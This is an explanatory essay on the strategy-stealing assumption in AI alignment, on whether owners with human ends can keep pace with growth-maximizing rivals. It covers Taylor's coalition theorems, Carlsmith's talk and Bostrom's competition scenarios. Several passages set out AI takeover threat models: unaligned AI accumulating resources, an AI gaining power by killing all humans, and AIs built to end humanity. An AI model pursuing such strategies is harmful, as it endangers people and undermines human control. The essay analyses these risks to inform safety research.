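# The strategy-stealing assumption: can owners with human ends keep pace with rivals who only want growth?

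## What the claim says and where it comes from

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim about long-run competition among AI systems and the people they serve. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to get AI systems to do what people want), set it out in a 2019 essay of the same name. In his example, humans control 99% of the world's resources, and AI with goals nobody wanted it to have (unaligned AI) controls the other 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human ends, in expectation.

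That hope would be justified if the humans could use the same plan as the unaligned AI. Otherwise, a smaller rival with a better plan could outgrow them despite their larger starting share. To match the AI, the humans could split into 99 groups, each holding 1% of resources and doing whatever the AI does. If every group is in the same position as the AI, each should expect to finish with about as much as the AI does, so together they should expect 99% of the total.

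This relies on Christiano's assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future".

Flexible influence means resources and power whose final use the holder can decide later. Examples include money, computing hardware, a strategic location, a good reputation, and a technology that takes decades to develop. This flexibility matters because people mostly do not know what they want from the far future. If they had to decide before they could compete, they would start at a serious disadvantage to an AI with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal). Christiano thinks that a good plan for almost any distant goal consists largely of accumulating flexible influence, and that accumulation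 works just as well for someone who has not yet picked a goal.

The assumption concerns how much influence people end up with, not how well they use it. They could hold 99% of everything and waste it. The assumption also leaves open whether 99% is enough. That depends on whether losing 1% of the universe means losing only 1% of its value or more than that, which is a question for moral philosophy.

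### Nash's argument about Hex

The name comes from a proof about board games. The standard example is Hex. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026) recounts that the Danish poet and scientist Piet Hein introduced the game in 1942 and that the mathematician John Nash reinvented it a few years later as a graduate student at Princeton. Two players take turns putting a stone on an empty cell. Each owns a pair of opposite sides of the board and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. Draws are impossible, since a full board always contains exactly one winning connection.

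Nash showed that the first player can always force a win. The argument, which *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) sets out in its modern form, runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose the second player has a winning strategy, a complete rule that gives a reply to every position and never loses.
2. The first player puts a stone anywhere and then pretends it is not there. She is now, as far as she is concerned, the second player, and she answers each of her opponent's moves with the winning rule.
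3. If the rule ever tells her to take the cell where the ignored stone already sits, she puts a stone on some other cell and ignores that one instead.
4. The rule therefore wins for her, because a spare stone of her own can never hurt her.
5. Both players now have a winning strategy, which is absurd. So the second player never had one, and since somebody must be able to force a win in a finite game without draws, the first player can.

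The proof works for Hex because the game is symmetrical, so any move open to one player has a counterpart for the other, and because an extra move never does harm. In chess, an extra move can do harm. In positions known as zugzwang, a player would rather pass but loses because she has to move. The proof also fails for Go. The first player can take over the second player's role by passing on her opening move, but she doesn't receive the points that modern rules award the second player as compensation for going second. This small difference in scoring is enough to block the proof, even though the board and legal moves are the same for both players.

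The first player in this argument "steals" a strategy her opponent could have had, without watching or imitating him. Christiano uses the phrase in the same way. He pictures the humans' AI searching for plans as well as the rival's AI does, not observing the rival's plan and copying it. A rival therefore doesn't refute the assumption just by keeping its plans secret.

Nash's proof shows that a winning strategy exists but not what it is. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) proved that, for two simple classes of games, finding a winning move is PSPACE-complete even when a strategy-stealing proof guarantees that there is one. This puts the problem among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and almost certainly beyond any fast method. Christiano needs more than a proof of existence, because his claim is about strategies that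 humans can actually use. He relies on alignment to provide them, since an aligned AI is supposed to give its user a way of finding plans as good as whatever the unaligned AI has.

### Why the proof does not carry over

The contest over the long-run future is not much like Hex. It has many players, who act at the same time and form alliances, and each ends up with a share of the future rather than a win or a loss. Without turns, there is no second player whose strategy a first player could steal. Nobody has shown that extra resources are always harmless, as an extra stone is in Hex. A stockpile may provoke an attack, and a new weapon may accidentally harm its owner.

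Christiano's argument therefore relies on a looser symmetry, with some support from a theorem Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. The theorem applies to constant-sum games, where the total payoff is fixed, so one side gains exactly what the others lose (they are unit-sum when the total is one).

Taylor points out a gap between her model and the world. In the model, all players choose from the same list of actions, so one player copies another by picking the same item. In the world, the ways an agent can gain resources depend on its situation. For example, expanding a nearby mine only works for a company that has one nearby. To copy that plan, a rival needs a more abstract method for turning its own situation into a plan for gaining resources. Taylor says it is not obvious how to read another agent's behavior as such a method.

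The strategy-stealing assumption gets its name and intuition from game theory, but whether that intuition holds for economies and armies is an empirical question that theorems about board games can't settle.

### What people use the phrase to mean

Strategy-stealing is hard to argue about partly because writers use the phrase for different things. Taken literally, it is a very strong claim about the world because it covers *any* strategy, so a single rival strategy with no equally good copy makes it false. That refutation is too easy to be interesting. An approximate version of the claim is more useful, and for each exception we should ask how much of the future owners with human ends would lose.

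Christiano mostly uses the strategy-stealing assumption as a default. He wanted to know what is taken for granted in arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing holds, then this AI design leads to an acceptable outcome". His essay lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, including unsolved alignment, and each is a problem that somebody could work on. Some readers found the list a good summary of what has to go right. Others thought that eleven serious exceptions show the assumption is more or less false and that people should stop using it. Both reactions are compatible with the same facts, because a default can be useful even if it often fails, as long as the failures are separate and we can say how large they are.

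Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, uses the phrase to describe a property of a single AI, or of the procedure that trains it. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), he calls a training procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if the AIs it produces are about equally good at pursuing any of the goals people might give them. He had earlier defined a very similar property called value-neutrality.

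To make "equally good" precise he needs a measure that treats easy goals and hard goals fairly. He takes a fixed probability distribution over possible ways of acting and ranks them by how well they serve some goal U. A system that picks at random from the top fraction q of this ranking is a quantilizer, and the smaller q is, the better it does. To rate an AI model M on the goal U, one finds the fraction q at which the quantilizer just matches M. The model's optimization power for that goal is then

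opt_U(M) = −log₂ q

so that every halving of q adds one bit. A training procedure passes Hubinger's test if this number has a small standard deviation across the relevant goals. Suppose an AI does as well as the top 1/1,024 of options when the goal is profit, which is 10 bits, and only as well as the top 1/8 when the goal is leaving the world in a good state, which is 3 bits. It fails badly.

The AI might still be perfectly obedient. Hubinger imagines an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, and presumably he also wants his family to be safe and other people to be happy. If the AI is far better at making money than at serving his other goals, he may give it a great deal of power in order to make money, without seeing that his other values will lose out in the long run. Or he may see this but have no choice, because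 Google's competitors are using similar systems. Hubinger thought that the training methods of the time did favor goals that are easy to measure.

Obedience does not remove this problem. It seems less severe for an owner who only wants flexible influence for now, since money and energy are about as easy to measure for a philanthropist as for anyone else. The problem would do more damage later, when the philanthropist tries to use those resources.

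### When every AI obeys its owner

Christiano's example sets humans against an AI whose goals nobody chose. Suppose instead that engineers have solved that problem completely, and every AI reliably tries to do what its owner wants, where the owner is the person or group whose instructions it carries out. (Alignment researchers call such an AI intent-aligned and its owner the principal.) Competition would continue among the owners.

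A human-centered principal is an owner who wants resources for human ends, such as survival, welfare, freedom, or time to reflect on what is worth doing. A growth maximizer values only the expansion of its own resources. It might be a person, a firm, or a system that somebody set up for the purpose and left running. The question is whether the human-centered principal can keep pace when each has AI as capable and as loyal as the other's.

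One argument that owners with human ends cannot keep pace is that humans are slower and more expensive than AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that premise in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He thinks that at the limit of what technology allows, biological human labor will be wildly uncompetitive for almost every job. He gives little weight to the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, because it assumes they can still pay for them.

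But he denies that the conclusion follows, because he distinguishes between labor, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. His example is a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard does the work, the parent's care for the children directs it, and the children, who are the object of that care, can be safe without helping the guard or being good at fighting burglars. In today's economy one person often fills all three roles, working on her own behalf for her own welfare, which makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that the three must succeed or fail together.

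The picture behind the strategy-stealing assumption has an AI in the guard's place. An owner's AI earns money, fights off attackers and brings back resources, which the owner then spends, away from the competition, on whatever the owner cares about. Because the AI does all the competing, human slowness doesn't matter. Carlsmith calls this picture "problematic in a zillion ways" and suspects that values may not be so neatly separated from the people who hold them. He still thinks the picture is right enough that whether human labor can compete and whether human values can compete are separate questions.

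His own wording of the assumption covers values in general. It says roughly that agents with good values have no inherent competitive disadvantage, because they can do what other agents do. On this view, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer gathers resources in exactly the same way, and the two differ only at the very end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips.

The assumption may be wrong, and Carlsmith separates two disadvantages that people tend to confuse. One is the extra effort of getting an AI to pursue good ends at all. Technical alignment research works on this problem, which disappears once every AI is obedient. The other comes from the ends themselves. An owner who refuses to lie gives up whatever lying would have gained, however loyal the AI is. This second disadvantage is a competitive tax, meaning the growth or security an owner gives up because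 of what it values.

The effect of such a tax depends heavily on whether it is one-off or compounding. Suppose two owners start out equal. If one loses a tenth of its resources at the outset and both then grow at the same rate, its share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. If it instead grows at 2% a year while its rival grows at 3%, its share falls to about 27% after a century and under 1% after five centuries.

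## The case that copying works

Defenders of the strategy-stealing assumption think that an owner with a good enough AI can keep the competitive tax small and face it only once. The only proven part of their case is a theorem by Jessica Taylor about a simple game. Most of the disagreement is over how closely the world resembles that game.

### Taylor's theorem

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, n players each choose an action from the same list. Some fact about the world, X, may also affect the result, and the players may not know it. Player i then receives a share

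s_i(X, A_1, …, A_n)

where A_1 to A_n are the actions chosen. No share is ever negative, and the shares always add up to one. The game is also symmetric: if two players swap actions, they swap shares, so a player's result depends on what she and the others do and never on who she is.

Players belong to coalitions, whose members can plan together and randomize together, for instance by tossing a coin that only they see. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over the combinations of actions its members might take.

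Taylor wanted to know how much a coalition can guarantee itself without good beliefs about some fact X. Suppose X determines which of two energy technologies will be profitable, and a rival has judged this correctly. A coalition that copies the rival will profit too, even if it doesn't know why the plan works.

Her Theorem 2 covers any coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. Given the policies of everyone else, the coalition has a policy that brings it at least (k−1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever X turns out to be. The proof is short:

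1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single rival with m players and policy π. The rival has at most 1/k of all players, so the coalition has at least (k−1) × m.
2. The coalition forms k−1 groups of m players each. Any players left over can do as they like.
3. Each group draws its actions from π, independently of the other groups.
4. There are now k groups of equal size, the rival and its k−1 copies, all following the same policy. By symmetry they all have the same expected share, v.
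5. The shares add up to one and none is negative, so k × v ≤ 1, which means v ≤ 1/k. The rival expects at most 1/k, and the coalition expects the rest, which is at least (k−1)/k.

For k = 100, suppose there are 1,000 players, of whom 10 belong to the rival and 990 to the coalition. The coalition splits into 99 groups of ten. All 100 groups, including the rival's, then have the same expected share, which can't be more than 1%, so the coalition expects at least 99%. This fills in the missing steps in Christiano's example of the 99 groups.

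The word "expects" covers two different situations. In some games every group ends up with 1%. In a winner-takes-all game, the coalition has a 99% chance of getting everything and a 1% chance of getting nothing. The theorem is only about the coalition's expected share, which is the same in both cases, but an owner who fears total loss would prefer the first.

### Why only a majority gets the guarantee

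Taylor's Theorem 1 shows that a minority can't hope for anything similar. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. A coalition with 51% of the players secretly picks a number at random and has all its members name it. Each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the coalition expects at least 99.9% of the prize, whatever policy the other 49% follow.

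A majority can copy a minority by splitting into smaller groups, but a minority can't copy a majority. The theorem therefore protects owners with human ends only if they jointly hold at least half of the resources. It doesn't protect an owner with 1% of the resources if the owners of the other 99% act as a bloc against her, so she has to hope that they also compete with each other.

The majority needs secrecy much less for copying than for the number game, where a spy who learned the number would ruin its plan. Taylor thinks that a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but each group in Theorem 2 only has to coordinate as many players as the rival does, so it needs no better secrecy than the rival has.

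### Three players who lose to two

Theorem 2 does not imply that a majority always gets at least its proportional share. Taylor and a reader briefly agreed on roughly that claim in the discussion under her post, until the reader noticed that it was wrong. A commenter, cousin_it, proposed a simple counterexample.

Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money equally. Suppose two players team up against the other three, with one of the pair choosing red and the other blue.

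If all three choose blue, the four blue players each pay a dollar to the pair's one red player. The pair gains $4 and loses $1, so it ends up $3 ahead and the three end up $3 behind. If two of the three choose blue and one chooses red, three blue players pay $3 in total to two red players, who get $1.50 each. The pair is then 50 cents ahead and the three are 50 cents behind. The same holds with the colors reversed, so the three lose whatever they choose, even if they see the pair's choices first.

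A player's share is their result in dollars plus one, divided by five. Together the three get at most (3 − 0.5)/5 = 50%, although they are 60% of the players. Theorem 2 guarantees them exactly this share, because 60% is between a half and two-thirds, so the largest k that applies is 2.

The proof also shows that the coalition falls 10% short because its three members don't divide evenly into groups of the rival's size. The three do best when two of them, one red and one blue, copy the rival pair. Each pair then gets 50%, and the fifth player, who has nobody to team up with, gets nothing.

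Because of this rounding problem, a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players may get only half, a loss of almost 17 percentage points. But a coalition with just under 99% is still guaranteed 98/99, or about 98.99%, so it loses about a hundredth of a percentage point. The color game therefore does little to weaken Christiano's example, where humans start with nearly everything. It would matter if owners with human ends held 60% and a single united rival held the rest.

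The game is also a bit peculiar because it penalizes players for being in the larger group. Some real contests resemble it. For example, a trading strategy usually earns less per investor as more investors adopt it. But this crowding hurts the rival as much as the players who copy it, so crowding alone doesn't give the rival a larger share.

### What a copy would look like outside the model

The larger gap, which Taylor herself pointed out, is that real plans depend on the planner's position, so it isn't clear what copying one would mean. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay that explains the argument using hedge funds, suggests a partial answer. It says that copying a plan takes both knowledge of the plan and the ability to carry it out, and that more of one can make up for less of the other.

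Suppose a competing fund makes money by training a large machine learning model on old financial data. Knowing only this wouldn't help a fund without good engineers, but even a fund with poor engineers could copy the strategy if it had the competitor's exact code and data. A very competent fund might need no information beyond "do the best thing to make money", because it could work out an equally profitable plan itself.

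If every owner has an equally capable AI, copying can be of this last kind. Christiano pictures it this way too, so he suggests copying ways of thinking instead of sequences of actions. An AI might gain power by killing all humans. Humans couldn't use that plan, but the thinking that produced it might also produce plans they can use.

This makes the idea of copying clearer but weakens the link to Taylor's theorem. The proof depends on equal groups getting equal results from the same policy. Two owners with equally clever AIs will get different results if one has land with copper under it and the other has a swamp. Such differences may average out across thousands of owners and opportunities. Christiano's argument depends on something like that, but Taylor's theorem doesn't show it.

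### The same investments, a different account

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano makes the case for copying mostly without mathematics. If an AI with unwanted goals would get rich by making certain investments, an AI working for a human can make the same investments on the human's behalf, because the return on a power plant, for example, doesn't depend on how its owner eventually plans to use the profits.

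He adds that a majority can imitate a minority, as in Taylor's model, and that the total is roughly fixed in the long run. The matter and energy that anyone can ever reach are finite. Everyone can get richer at once while there is room to expand, but once growth has used up that room, more for one owner means less for another. So a constant-sum game is a better picture of the far future than of the next ten years.

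One objection is that the rival starts from a specific goal and works backward to a plan. An AI can't literally do this if its owner hasn't decided what she wants. Christiano replied that the strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that people can translate such a plan into one for gaining flexible influence.

Owners don't have to copy everything a rival does. If a paperclip maximizer spends its money on making paperclips, nobody needs to copy that, because the paperclips don't increase its power. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that the damage from such spending is limited to whatever the rival already had. Owners do have to match the plans that make power grow, and a slightly worse copy of those plans is good enough only if the disadvantage is one-off and doesn't compound.

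### Accumulate first, convert later

The assumption leads to a two-stage plan. While the competition lasts, the owner's AI gathers resources and reinvests nearly all of them. Once the resources have owners who can defend them, the owner converts her share into whatever she values. During the first stage she behaves almost exactly like a growth maximizer, so her values give a competitor very little to exploit.

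The owner has to give her AI the right kind of instruction. Christiano had in mind something like telling it to make money and make sure that she stays in control of the company and its profits, or, better still, to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He did not mean instructions like "start a car company", which would limit the AI to the owner's own business sense.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long disputed the assumption with Christiano, thought this answer conflicted with Christiano's other work. When Christiano argued that his AI designs were safe, he had described much more modest tasks, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An AI that does only modest tasks may be safe, but it will not keep up with a rival that plans decades ahead. Dai suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" to mean modest tasks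 when discussing safety and ambitious ones when discussing competition.

Christiano answered that the modest tasks are a step in training. The AI that people finally deploy would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgments about which resources are useful would reflect all the relevant information that rival AIs have. The owner still wants her AI to collect the resources that will help her, even though she may be unable to tell which ones they are.

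An AI that simply does what it is told is therefore not enough for the plan. The AI also has to understand which kinds of influence will last and what it would take for the owner to stay in control of them. Christiano's answer works if every AI is obedient in this stronger sense, but that is a large assumption.

The plan also depends on how the owner's spending changes as she gets richer. Suppose two owners start with $100 each and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests everything, and the second spends $1 a year on living well. In the long run, it is as if the second had started with $90, so her wealth settles at 90% of her rival's. If she instead spends 1% of her wealth each year, her first-year spending is nearly the same, but the loss compounds. After a century she has only 37% as much as her rival, and the gap keeps widening.

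This is why it matters so much to defenders that the spending can be delayed. Carl Shulman, another researcher on the subject, has estimated that serving good ends would take very few resources. For people who care mainly about the present, Christiano proposes counting only the part of their preferences that concerns the long run. An AI that cares more about the long run then gets a one-time advantage, and the competition continues as before. Dai objected that if people would, on reflection, want to have put more weight on the far future, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the universe might have been worth.

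A different model suggests that the second stage is the more delicate one. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers a population of AIs in which aligned ones leave a share of resources to humans and misaligned ones keep that share for their own goals. The aligned population is evolutionarily stable if and only if the expected penalty for misalignment is at least as large as the share that aligned AIs give up. A light penalty is therefore enough if they give up 2%, but a very heavy one is needed if they give up 60%.

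The model is about misaligned AIs, but the same reasoning seems to apply to obedient AIs whose owners differ in how much they spend. An owner who is still accumulating wealth gives up almost no growth and needs little protection. When she starts spending her wealth on parks, hospitals and long lives, she gives up a lot of growth, and a rival who has kept reinvesting can use his greater wealth against her. So before she starts, she needs to be fairly sure that the competition is over or that her defenses will hold without further growth.

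### Greenblatt's narrower claim

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defends a more limited version. He claims only that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would be mostly constant-sum for longtermists, people who think most of what matters lies in the far future. They care mainly about long-run resources, and one side's gain in these is mostly another's loss.

He allows for exceptions such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything it reaches. The total isn't fixed in that case, because somebody could destroy all of it. He also accepts that copying may require aggressive or unpleasant measures. An owner might have to live in a bunker sealed against engineered diseases and strictly limit which ideas reach her.

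Greenblatt described two AI companies in reply to the claim that a team that insists on keeping its humans in charge will lose to one that doesn't. Company A wants power only for AI systems descended from its own. Company B wants its human members to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

If B's humans have solved alignment, their AI can pursue power exactly as A's does. It spends a tiny fraction of its resources on keeping them alive and lets them decide how to use the resources in the long run. Even if the winner takes everything, B has an almost 50% chance of winning.

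If alignment hasn't been solved, B must stop to work on it. Suppose that takes a month and succeeds half the time. B must now have started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, and its AI must turn out aligned. Its chance of success falls to 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it was. Greenblatt concludes that the danger comes from failing at alignment, and that keeping humans in charge adds little to it. He expects B's handicap to be temporary and thinks his opponents expect it to be permanent.

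The example assumes part of what it is meant to show. B's near-50% chance follows from the premise that supporting the humans takes few resources and that deferring to them doesn't slow the AI down. Anyone who thinks human supervision takes time or resources every week will reject that premise. But the example does show where the disagreement lies, since both sides could accept its structure and argue about how much time and resources the humans require.

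Greenblatt concludes only that some humans would keep control, and he doesn't think a typical person should find this reassuring. Most people might lose their jobs and depend on the few who hold power. Many might die in conflicts, and groups that weren't ruthless enough, or that didn't defer enough to their AIs, might lose their influence. All this could happen even if human owners as a class kept most of the long-run resources.

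Dai rejects the constant-sum premise. He designed a small game in which a cautious player surrenders to one willing to risk ruin for both. He also thinks a race to colonize space could consume much of what the racers are competing for. Greenblatt doubts that the race would consume that much.

Taylor's proof uses the fixed total only at step 5. Without it, the rival and its copies still have equal expected shares, so a majority that copies keeps its lead over the rival. But the majority is no longer guaranteed a minimum payoff, because 99% of a ruined world may be worth very little. An owner who cares about the total may then decide not to copy a destructive strategy, even though her AI could, while a growth maximizer who cares only about relative position has no such reason to hold back.

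### What the argument needs

Taken together, the defenders' case depends on these conditions:

- Each owner's AI finds and carries out plans about as well as the rival's does, and quickly enough that the rival doesn't secure a permanent lead first.
- The owner actually gives the order to accumulate, and nobody tricks or pressures her into changing it.
- Human ends cost little during the competition, and the cost doesn't grow in step with wealth.
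- The owner stays alive and able to give instructions until the time comes to convert.
- The total is close enough to fixed that nobody gains much by risking a disaster for everyone, or by threatening one.
- Most valuable positions have a substitute, so that whoever gets the first copper mine, patent or orbit doesn't shut out all later arrivals.
- Owners with human ends jointly hold a majority, or else their rivals don't unite against them.
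- An owner who finally stops reinvesting can defend what she has against those who continue.

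## The case that human values are a handicap in competition

Critics argue that what an owner cares about can affect whether she wins, even if her AI is as capable as anyone's and does exactly what she wants. The defenders' plan assumes that she can put her values aside while her AI competes and take them up again afterwards, but critics doubt that values can be separated from competition so easily.

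Carlsmith makes this case at length in his 2025 talk. He worries that, because power wins competitions and is not the same as goodness, any trade of goodness for power may make an owner more likely to win. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, and enough reflection on what is good. A very demanding employer gives people only as much vacation as they need to keep working. He fears that under enough competition, employers would treat consciousness the same way and look for workers who can do without it.

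Carlsmith admits that the worry is vague. Obedient AI removes only part of it, because owners' human ends would still put them at a disadvantage against rivals who only want growth. He thinks this disadvantage is the cleanest explanation for why many people find the future frightening even if alignment is solved.

### Costs that come from what a goal contains

Some of Carlsmith's examples are familiar from fiction, where the villain will lie, cheat and steal and the hero won't. Less obviously, an owner may have frail human bodies to protect. She may spend heavily to ensure her successors share her values, while a rival who doesn't care what his successors want saves the money. People may be easier to persuade of some values than of others. And an owner who stops to ask whether a strategy is wrong may lose to one who never asks, even if the second would, on reflection, be horrified by his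 own conduct.

An optimist might reply that free societies have competed very well over the past hundred years, but Carlsmith thinks that is too small a sample. People have tried only a few of the possible political arrangements, and an untried one that is more tyrannical or exploitative might do better.

These handicaps are a problem for the two-stage plan because an owner can't postpone all of them. She can put off building hospitals until the competition is over. But if she objects to the strategy itself, for instance because it involves torture, copying it now still means torturing people, whatever good she does later. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai described an extreme case. The best way to gain resources might be to run large numbers of suffering digital minds, or a rival might deliberately choose such a method so that nobody with a conscience could copy it. Christiano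 replied that it wasn't clear to him whether this was possible. Dai didn't explain how the suffering would be useful, and until somebody does, the example is only a logical possibility.

Whether this case is plausible may depend on what one means by values. In response to Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* on the forum LessWrong, a reader distinguished two meanings. Values can be goals that have nothing to do with how their holder survives, like a paperclip maximizer's interest in paperclips. They can also be the habits by which an animal or a traditional culture survives and spreads. Strategy-stealing looks natural for values that are goals, since two people with different goals can use the same methods. It makes much less sense if the values are methods, because anyone who copies a rival's methods then gives up their own values for the rival's.

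### Bostrom's earlier version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument two decades earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He disputed the comfortable view that evolution, which produced minds and civilizations from simple replicators, will continue in a good direction. His two scenarios feature uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers.

In the first scenario, uploads learn to connect parts of different minds. An upload that needs arithmetic rents time on a specialist module, so it has no reason to keep its own ability. Others rent the ability to use language, and eventually even the ability to make decisions about their personal lives. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and in time they lose out. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant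 society with nobody conscious in it. In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition favors those who do only dull work, and love, humor, games and friendship disappear.

Bostrom thinks present prosperity is poor evidence against such outcomes. Human behavior is not currently well adapted to leaving as many descendants as possible. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, but that depends on people wanting few children and taking years to raise them. A population of uploads might double in days. If they copied themselves freely, average income would fall toward subsistence, and few of them could spend time on anything but work.

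Neither scenario refutes the strategy-stealing assumption by itself, because both are about minds that must compete for themselves. An owner in Christiano's picture leaves the competing to her AI and can keep her own mind as it is. Bostrom agrees that machines without consciousness could be useful to conscious beings. They might even take a growing share of resources and still do good, provided they increased the total enough.

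His paper is more of a threat to the assumption where he considers something close to the defenders' two-stage plan. He calls agents who keep consciousness and an interest in the good things of life eudaemonic agents. Perhaps they could invest in whatever is most productive and spend the returns on living well later. He gives three reasons why this might fail:

- More efficient rivals may become strong enough to rob them, either by force or by getting governments to pass unfair laws.
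- Their own values, or those of their descendants, may change over the ages. Their numbers then shrink unless equally many others convert in the opposite direction.
- If a million people each want flourishing beings to exist in the distant future, each may leave the expense to the rest, so nobody pays.

Obedient AI doesn't help against robbery when the robber's AI is equally obedient. It helps somewhat with values that change over time, because an AI could keep following old instructions for a very long time, although the owner or her heirs may revise them. The free-rider problem mostly concerns people who want somebody to flourish and don't mind who, since an owner who wants to flourish herself has every reason to pay for it.

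Bostrom also distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents might be outcompeted. They might lose everything and die out, or they might keep all they have while their share of the world's wealth shrinks toward zero. He counts even the second as a disaster, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported good lives.

Bostrom thinks some eudaemonic agents could survive a war over resources. In nature, when two species compete for the same niche, the less efficient one usually dies out. But intelligent agents can form alliances, and they would be unlikely to divide neatly into eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic sides. If advanced agents can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents may get good terms from the side that wins and be safe from then on. Bostrom still considers this route harmful and risky, and prefers a single world authority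 that could prevent the contest.

### When an agreement can help

Suppose two civilizations race to settle the galaxies, and both burn much of what they find to travel faster. Each would rather go slowly, but neither dares to while the other is racing. Carlsmith treats this as a contest that leaves everyone worse off, like an arms race between countries that would both prefer smaller arsenals. A binding agreement would solve the problem. Such agreements are often hard to reach, but everyone involved has a reason to want one, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will make them easier.

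A contest that one side wins *because of* its values is a harder problem, since the winner may have no reason to stop. Carlsmith complains that people often confuse the two, and he thinks even *Meditations on Moloch*, a well-known essay about destructive competition, doesn't distinguish them adequately.

His main example is a rival with locust-like values. Locusts, as he uses the word, want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, but a paperclip maximizer wouldn't, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. If burning galaxies does give a lead in reaching new ones, a human-centered owner can match the locust only by destroying the galaxies she was competing for.

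An owner with human ends can gain by negotiating with a paperclip maximizer, but not with a locust, which wants only growth. Suppose that she and the maximizer would take 50 galaxies each, and that racing wastes a fifth of every galaxy. Each would end up with the equivalent of 40, so an agreement to go slowly is worth ten galaxies to each of them. A locust doesn't regard the wasted fifth as a loss, so it gains nothing from the same agreement. Carlsmith compares a locust to a program that always cheats in a game where players can cooperate or cheat, which makes cooperating with it pointless.

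This is a good argument about agreements to consume less, but other agreements are possible. A locust might accept a border if a war would use up ships and fuel it could otherwise use to grow elsewhere. Carlsmith rules this out by supposing that locusts also love building weapons. That is an extra assumption, since a rival that only wants to grow would presumably see weapons as a drain on its resources.

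### Christiano's eleven failures, sorted

Christiano's list of eleven ways the assumption could fail does not include locusts. In the comments under Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of the eleven into groups: some goals are easier to serve than others, some owners want more than influence, and some contests are not constant-sum. The table gives Finnveden's grouping and adds what changes once every AI obeys its owner.

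| What could go wrong | Finnveden's grouping | Does obedient AI remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can align AI | Some goals are easier to serve | Yes |
| Values drift from one generation to the next | Not sorted | Partly, since an AI can keep to old instructions |
| Firms and governments are hard to align too | Some goals are easier to serve | Partly, where obedient AIs replace human staff |
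| Human bodies are fragile | Easier goals; wanting more than influence | No |
| Persuasion can corrupt an owner's judgment | Easier goals; wanting more than influence | No |
| Some values are easier to argue for | Easier goals; wanting more than influence | No |
| Rivals can bargain with threats | Not constant-sum | No |
| Reckless rivals accept risks that fall on everyone | Not constant-sum | No |
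| People unite more easily around simple goals | Some goals are easier to serve | No |
| Influence may depend on simulations of civilizations like ours | Not sorted | No |
| Owners care about what happens along the way | Wanting more than influence | No |

Obedience therefore removes the failure that Christiano said was most salient to him, but leaves at least eight others. Their number alone doesn't show how bad this is for the defenders, because eight small one-off losses would matter less than a single loss that compounds.

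Human survival belongs to two groups because people value staying alive for its own sake, and their AI may also need living humans to tell it what to use the resources for. Even an owner who didn't care about her own life might therefore have to protect it. A rival with a fixed goal doesn't need to keep anyone alive to tell it what to pursue.

Finnveden links recklessness to free riding. Everyone benefits when the risk of human extinction falls, but a group with 1% of the world has much less reason to pay for this than a group with 50%. The small group can leave the expense to the large one, put its own money into growth, and gain share. Even a group with ordinary values could do this if it started small.

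Dai suggested adding to the list people who might want everyone dead, for example to end all suffering, and could build AIs for that purpose. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage. Such a person has nothing to keep safe, and destroying things is usually easier than protecting them. Copying this strategy would not serve a human-centered owner's ends, just as copying a locust's would not.

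### Would anyone have locust-like values?

Carlsmith concedes that his choice of opponent is slightly unfair. He can search every possible set of values for one that human ends do badly against, and it would be astonishing if there were none. Real competitors come from a much smaller pool. A member of his audience added that many handicaps could affect either side, since a villain may also have scruples or something vulnerable to protect.

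If every AI is obedient, a locust can't arise through a mistake in training, so somebody has to want one. Bostrom was sure that at least some people alive today would, as uploads, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to spread. Even if these people started as a small minority, their descendants could come to dominate. He was less worried about random copying errors, because good error correction can make them negligible. But he thought nobody could fully predict how minds will change as they learn, grow and acquire new abilities.

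The pressure might also be gradual. Someone who starts to value money or growth for its own sake may get a slight edge over someone who sees them only as means, and competition would then favor people who value them for their own sake a little more. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks capitalism already works like this. Another listener pointed out that the first locusts would therefore be half-locusts, and asked how to think about those. Carlsmith answered that the same worries apply in a weaker form.

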